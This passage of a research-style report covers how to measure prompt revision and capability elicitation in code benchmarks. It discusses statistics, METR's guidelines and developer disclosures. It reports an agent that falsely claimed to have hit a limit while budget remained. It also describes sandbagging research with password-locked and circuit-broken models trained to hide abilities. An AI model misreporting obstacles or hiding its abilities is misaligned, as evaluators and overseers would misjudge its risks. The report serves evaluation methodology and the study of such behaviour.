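2. Software compares each proposal with the current prompt on up to 250 other tasks. A task counts as +1 if the proposal fixes a failure, −1 if it breaks a success, and 0 otherwise. The best proposal replaces the current prompt only if its average exceeds a minimum margin.
3. After several rounds, the software chooses the prompt that does best on a third group of 250 tasks.
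4. The researchers score that prompt on the remaining 637 tasks, with one program per task.

HERO raised pass@1 on the final tasks from 47.9% with the starting prompt to 52.6%. The optimizer from *GEPA* (2025), an earlier system of the same kind, reached 50.1%. On data-science tasks from DSCodeBench, HERO raised the score from 44.7% to 54.8%, and GEPA's optimizer reached 52.1%.

Here the prompt was revised using tests from different tasks than the ones used for scoring. Each final task gets one attempt with each prompt, so extra attempts can't explain the gain, and nobody could have added a hint after seeing a final task fail. The search for a better prompt may use thousands of program runs, but all of them are on the other groups of tasks. General instructions might still raise the score by teaching the model a benchmark's conventions, which is useful but is weak evidence of its ability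 to find algorithms.

HERO also has an optional second stage that can revise each final program up to three times, based on what happens when the program runs. This raised the BigCodeBench score by another 1.2 points. The extra attempts might explain that gain, and Lu and colleagues don't compare it with plain resampling.

### Fitting a prompt to visible tests

More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass the visible tests. Suppose 5% of the programs written for a task are wrong but pass its three visible tests. Ten attempts will then produce at least one such program about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Someone who stops at the first visible pass may therefore end up with a faulty program and a description that seems to have worked.

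The same thing can happen when software chooses between prompts. The software is more likely to keep a prompt that gets a lucky score, and that score tends to fall when the prompt is tested again. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from competition mathematics. When a prompt produced by a search was rerun unchanged on the same 45 training problems, the model got five fewer right.

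A prompt chosen for its higher score may be no better than the original on new questions. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tested prompt optimizers on tasks other than coding. For graduate-level science questions, a strategy that learned only from failures chose a prompt that had beaten the original on 150 calibration questions. On 150 new questions, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 62.2%. The same strategy raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 34.0% to 67.7%, so prompt optimization can produce large real gains, but the score used to choose a prompt doesn't measure them reliably.

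### A protocol for a single task

An evaluator who wants to know whether a revision helped on one task can do the following:

1. **Divide the tests before starting.** Nobody looks at results on the hidden tests until all the revising is over.
2. **Log every attempt.** The log should contain each prompt, program and visible test result, as well as the model version and temperature. Abandoned wordings count as attempts.
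3. **Revise within a fixed limit.** Stop when a program passes the visible tests or after, say, eight attempts.
4. **Resample the original description equally often.** Use the same limit, stopping rule and settings, with the temperature above 0.
5. **Add irrelevant text as a control.** Put text of the same length and layout as the final addition into the original description, and allow the same number of attempts.
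6. **Score the results on the hidden tests.** Each condition submits one program, chosen by the visible tests.

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt shows whether the model responds to the content of an addition or just to a longer prompt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used this control with small models. Some prompts contained a failed program and facts from running it, and others contained the same program with generic bullet points in the same format. The models solved more tasks with the facts, although the result reversed in a small follow-up sample. This control can't replace resampling, because irrelevant text may do harm, as it did when Pan and colleagues put it in models' answers. A revision that beats harmful text could still be no better than the original prompt.

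With a single task, steps 3 to 6 give only one pass or failure per condition. To find out whether the final wording is better, the evaluator should stop editing it and run each version many more times. Suppose the evaluator generates 20 new programs from each version, and the hidden tests are passed by 4 from the original description, 5 from the version with the irrelevant text, and 15 from the revision. According to Fisher's exact test, which compares two such proportions, a gap as large as that between 4 and 15 would occur only about 0.1% of the time if the wording made no difference.

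The revision clearly helps in this example, but the model already solved the task 20% of the time with the original description. If the evaluator needed six attempts to find the better wording, six attempts with the original would have solved the task at least once 74% of the time. The better wording therefore makes the model more reliable, but the result doesn't show that it gave the model access to an ability it couldn't otherwise use. To find out whether the added text clarified the task or supplied the method, the evaluator still has to test the clarifications on their own.

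### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

With many tasks, an evaluator can apply the protocol to each one and count how often revision and resampling lead to different results. Here is an invented example with 100 tasks:

| | Revision solves it | Revision fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Resampling solves it** | 30 | 4 |
| **Resampling fails** | 14 | 52 |

Revision solves 44 tasks and resampling solves 34. McNemar's test, which Pan and colleagues used on supplied comments, needs only the two counts where the methods differ, 14 and 4. With b and c as these counts and m as the smaller one, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven, if neither method is better, is

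p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + … + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c)

where the result is capped at 1. For 14 and 4, this gives 2 × 4,048/262,144, or about 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that revision did better.

The totals alone aren't enough to calculate this. If both methods had solved 20 tasks, only revision another 24, and only resampling another 14, the totals would still be 44 and 34. But p would be 0.14, because the methods' results would differ on many more tasks, and a difference of ten could more easily be chance.

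İşcan used this test on 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each method had four new attempts, and a success required a program that passed both the visible and hidden tests. Plain resampling succeeded in 25 cases where showing the model its failed code did not, and the reverse happened in 7. When the prompt also included facts from running the failed code, it tied with plain resampling at 26 successes each.

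The test is reliable only if the comparison is fair. For the Copilot study, it would give a p-value of almost zero, because 53 exercises went from failure to success and none the reverse. But Denny and colleagues retried only the 87 exercises that Copilot had failed, so no exercise could have gone from success to failure. Rerunning those exercises with their descriptions unchanged would also have produced a one-sided result.

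## Reporting elicited results in capability evaluations

When a revised prompt produces better results than the original, evaluators must decide whether to count the improvement in the model's score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines on this in 2024. It designed them mainly for evaluating autonomous ability, which is what a model can do as an agent without help.

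METR wants the score to reflect what a model could do after moderate further work on its prompts, tools and training. One reason is that someone might steal a model, or download it legitimately, and train it further. Another is that the users of a popular model will collectively try many prompts. A third is that a developer could have adjusted a model to fail the evaluation's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

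### Which failures to fix

The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, provides a command line and a way to manage long tasks, and lets the model reason step by step. METR then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of its token budget left | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
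| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and leave whatever remains |

A spurious failure can have a large effect on the score but doesn't reflect the model's underlying ability. Its fix would work on almost any set of tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix could cause problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that learns to check its work less may start missing its mistakes.

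Evaluators look for fixes on a development set, a group of tasks they may use to tune prompts, tools and training. They must address every spurious failure there, as well as either all other major types of failure or the five most important causes. If they choose the five causes, they may stop once new types of failure start to appear. They then run the model on a separate test set to get the final score.

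### Advice for every task and hints for one

METR calls a failure spurious if the model lacks a few generally useful facts, such as the current date or how its tools work, and the evaluator could solve the problem by putting the same text in every prompt. The failure is real if the model needs a fact or hint that applies only to a particular task. If an agent gets a low score for a reasonable interpretation of ambiguous instructions, METR treats the failure as a bug in the task, which the evaluator should correct.

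In a hypothetical task that asks for the second largest number in a list, evaluators could add "consider repeated values and empty lists before writing code" to every prompt, so its effect would count as elicitation. Adding "count repeated values once" corrects an ambiguity in the task. If the model still fails with that clarification and succeeds only when told to "remove duplicates, sort, take the second from the end", its failure with the clarification alone is a real failure.

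Separating development tasks from test tasks helps enforce the rule. Evaluators who write hints for individual development tasks gain almost nothing on the test set, because a hint to remove duplicates and sort, for example, won't help a model shift the rows of an array. Without separate test tasks, the rule is easier to get around. Someone could put the solutions to all 100 tasks of a benchmark in every prompt. METR's wording excludes this, because the facts have to be few and generally applicable, but how general they are is a matter of degree. A reminder of how OpenMP works would help with all 60 parallel tasks in ParEval and almost none in HumanEval.

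Correcting test tasks also brings back the problem of retrying only after failures. METR asks evaluators to read every test run that got less than the best possible score, so they are more likely to notice an ambiguity in a task the model failed than in one it passed. Evaluators could avoid this bias by having someone who hasn't seen the results check all the tasks for ambiguities, and by running each corrected task several times and using its average pass rate.

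Some upward bias is acceptable for METR's purpose, because an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities would rather overestimate than underestimate them. The guidelines therefore let evaluators exclude or rerun runs, but not to lower the total score, and METR regards a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may correct a suspicious success by altering and rerunning a task only if they find a clear bug in the code or a new human trial shows that the task has become much easier. The resulting score is reasonable as a cautious estimate of risk, but it shouldn't be ranked against scores from unaltered prompts.

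### The final report and its declarations

Evaluators finish with a report that explains each failure on the test set and discusses any warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the prompts fit the development tasks too closely. Widely varying scores on the same task are another warning sign. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which could mean that the instructions are ambiguous, or that the agent sometimes crashes or makes a lucky guess.

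The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin, the allowance they add for later improvements, is large enough. They don't have to prove that none of 100 untried strategies would work. METR would ideally like someone to check these declarations later, by having another team try to raise the score or by comparing the forecast with what the model turns out to do.

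The rule on hints affects whether evaluators can honestly make the first declaration. The researchers in the Copilot study knew that explaining the algorithm was an easy way to raise the score dramatically. They could still have made the declaration, but only because METR doesn't count task-specific hints as elicitation.

METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure are natural groups.

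### Later official guidance

Government institutes have since adopted the separation of tuning from testing, but not METR's three kinds of failure. In July 2026, nine countries and the EU published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, joint advice for outside evaluators, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They recommend splitting a benchmark into separate groups, with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. They describe reporting results on the tuning data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They also advise evaluators to record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect, including changes they later dropped.

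The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and they would not suit every benchmark. For example, a quarter of the 166 exercises in the Copilot study is about 41. If a model solved half of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so most improvements from prompt revision would be too small to detect.

The network treats making task instructions less ambiguous as an ordinary step of elicitation, whereas METR classes it as fixing a bug. The network advises evaluators to categorize failures systematically but doesn't specify the categories or say what to do about a hint that only one task needs. Much of its advice builds on US draft guidelines from January 2026, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as preliminary.

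Before seeing any results, evaluators could decide which prompt additions count as clarifications and which count as hints. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a method before collecting data. Writing the distinction down in advance would prevent an evaluator from reclassifying a hint as a clarification after a failure.

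### A model alone and a model with a user

METR's rule suits evaluations of an agent that works alone. If an evaluation is meant to measure what a person can achieve with a model, it may be appropriate to include the same hint.

The main argument for excluding hints is that an autonomous agent has nobody to supply them. It has to find the algorithm itself, and a score obtained with an expert's editorial measures only the rest of the work. An evaluator can also keep adding detail until the model only has to translate instructions into Python, as Codex did with some of the probability questions. The score then depends on how much the evaluator knows and is willing to explain, so two teams could get very different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

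For assisted use, leaving out the hints can be just as misleading. Suppose a model reliably completes nine of a project's ten steps but always fails the tenth. Working alone, it never finishes the project, but a user who can do only the tenth step could finish it every time with the model's help. An autonomous score of 0% would give false reassurance if the project is dangerous, and would lead a company to reject a useful tool if it is ordinary software. Users usually check a model's output, notice mistakes and explain what they want, so a test without this feedback may not reflect how they use it.

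This argument justifies counting a hint only if the intended user could have written it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly notes that malicious users differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the results, and their computing resources. The same model may therefore need separate assisted scores for novices and experts.

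Even when a prompt includes only help that the relevant user could give, the score doesn't show how much the model contributed. Someone who can explain how to average the lengths of certain strings could probably have written the function without Copilot. Measuring the model's contribution requires a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with similar people who don't. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves such studies out of its advice on automated evaluation, which is sensible because rerunning a benchmark with better prompts can't replace the comparison group.

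### How much an evaluation can miss

If evaluators exclude task-specific hints, their general preparation of the model must be good enough to bring out its abilities. METR measured how much this preparation matters by testing versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services and answering difficult questions. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

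In METR's simplest agent program, GPT-4 had a success rate of about 5% before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and about 30% in the June 2023 version. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, about as much as its most advanced agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the rate to 38%, but the additional 8 points were not statistically significant.

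These results suggest that better prompts and tools add little once a developer has trained a model well. METR says it may have overestimated the gains, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version and included some groups of tasks only after an agent had succeeded on part of them. It may also have underestimated them, because it left out several obvious techniques. With the same model, two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, which shows that poor preparation can hide ability.

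Evaluators usually cannot know how much ability an evaluation has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they know it has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers then tried to bring out those abilities without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when the demonstrations covered a narrow range of tasks. When there were no demonstrations but someone could judge the answers, rewarding good answers during training also often worked, though less reliably.

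In 2025, other researchers tested prompting and training on models whose abilities were hidden more thoroughly. They made these models by applying circuit breaking to password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that circuit breaking makes the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is missing.

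On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting methods such as giving the model worked examples and writing the beginning of its answer still brought out the hidden ability. On programming problems from APPS, prompting failed with the new type of model, and only fine-tuning or training the model not to refuse recovered the coding ability.

An evaluator who has tried many prompts without success therefore can't conclude that a model is unable to write the program. The result doesn't make hidden abilities likely in ordinary models, though, because the researchers deliberately trained these models to fail. Training is also an imperfect test of existing ability, because a model can learn something new from demonstrations. The researchers knew what ability they had hidden, but an evaluator of an ordinary model doesn't know what it could already do.

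General advice can also make a large difference to current agents. In a June 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions for a poem generator so that its poems would score highly with a hidden AI judge. The agent had to infer the judge's preferences from a limited budget of scores. The researchers added one note to the prompt stating that the task was learnable and that near-perfect instructions existed, and another advising the agent to keep testing different ideas. They also had a fresh agent take over, with a summary of the work so far, whenever the previous one submitted its result. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. For GPT-5.5, with a budget of 1,000 scores, the learnability note alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale.

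Neither note revealed anything about a particular judge's taste, so under METR's rule the gain counts as elicitation. But the first note contained a fact that the agent could not have known. Someone working on an ordinary optimization problem can't be sure that a near-perfect solution exists, and stopping early may be right. Extra computation may also explain part of the gain, since agents with the notes used about 1.3 times as many tokens in the runs with a budget of 10,000.

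Simply telling the agent to keep working after each submission was less effective. In 13 of 15 runs, it claimed that it had reached a limit or run out of ideas, with an average of more than half the budget unused. Long tasks like this one involve many decisions about what to try and when to stop, which may be why general advice helped more here than it did on contest problems that require a single program.

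### What developers disclose

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers both autonomous and assisted use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires companies that sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These must minimize the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. They must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and how the developer expects it to be used. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and extra computation. This wording seems to allow an expert's hints if the likely misuser is an expert.

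The institute also compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for their 2025 models. Anthropic reported revising prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after analyzing failures in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reported using customized training, agent programs and prompts for GPT-5 "where relevant", in the institute's words, but didn't specify which evaluations used which technique. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max.

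These descriptions are too general to show what a prompt contributed. Analyzing failures is good practice if the evaluator then tests the new prompt on other questions. If Anthropic scored its revised prompts on the same questions, Davis's objection to retrying after wrong answers would apply. The institute's comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic did so.

The UK AI Security Institute has its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test data out of tuning. They also report changes that didn't help. Reporting these keeps other teams from repeating the work and lets readers see how many prompts an evaluator tried before finding the one in the report.

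### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, is an example of a test with results reported under two setups. In July 2026, OpenAI complained that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the beginning of long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarize earlier moves. According to The Decoder, the benchmark's organizers, ARC Prize, replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

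The two settings are the same for every game and contain no information about how to win, so they are elicitation in METR's sense. ARC Prize now publishes standard and adapted scores with separate labels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapted one shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), 100% on the adapted one.

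### A sample report

The Copilot study also needs two scores, with more explanation because its added text differed from task to task. A short report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | GitHub Copilot, July 2022 |
| Tasks | All 166 Python exercises on CodeCheck |
| Verbatim pass rate | 79 of 166 (47.6%) |
| Assisted pass rate | 132 of 166 (79.5%) |
| Authors of the revisions | Two researchers able to solve the exercises |
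| Information they had | The failing tests, with none held back for the final score |
| Text they added | Clarifications and strategy hints; split among the 53 revised successes unknown |
| Attempts per revised exercise | Not recorded |
| Reruns of the original description | None |

The verbatim rate is the safer figure for what Copilot could do alone, but it may be too low because some of the descriptions were faulty. Let c be the number of revised successes for which a clarification alone would have been enough. The pass rate with fair descriptions would then be

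(79 + c) / 166

At least three of the 53 successes came from strategy hints added to descriptions that were already clear on the point Copilot got wrong. These were the exercises on averaging string lengths, moving negative numbers to the front and shifting the rows of an array. So c is at most 50, and the rate is between 47.6% and 77.7%. If c were 15, for example, the rate would be 56.6%. Even this range assumes that every success counted in c was due to the clarification, although some may have been due to the extra attempts.

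An evaluator would have to check all 166 descriptions by the same standard before removing any faulty exercises, rather than remove only those that Copilot failed. Denny and colleagues classified four of the 34 unsolved exercises as ambiguous and four as lacking necessary information. Removing these eight would raise the verbatim rate to 79 of 158, or 50.0%. But the researchers looked systematically for such faults only among the failures, and at least one exercise that Copilot solved after revision also had an incorrect description.

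Unlike the unassisted rate, the assisted rate measures success with a user's help, so a report should say which users it applies to. A report could fairly say that Copilot solved 79.5% of the exercises when people who could solve them revised the failed prompts, with access to the test results and no fixed limit on attempts. A teacher who wants to know how well students would do with Copilot would need a study of students.

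The missing split can be partly recovered because the researchers recorded the final description of every exercise. Two people could independently sort the additions into clarifications, strategy hints and mixtures of both. The mixtures would require running the clarification without the hint, several times per exercise, on the July 2022 version of Copilot, but Copilot has since moved to newer models.
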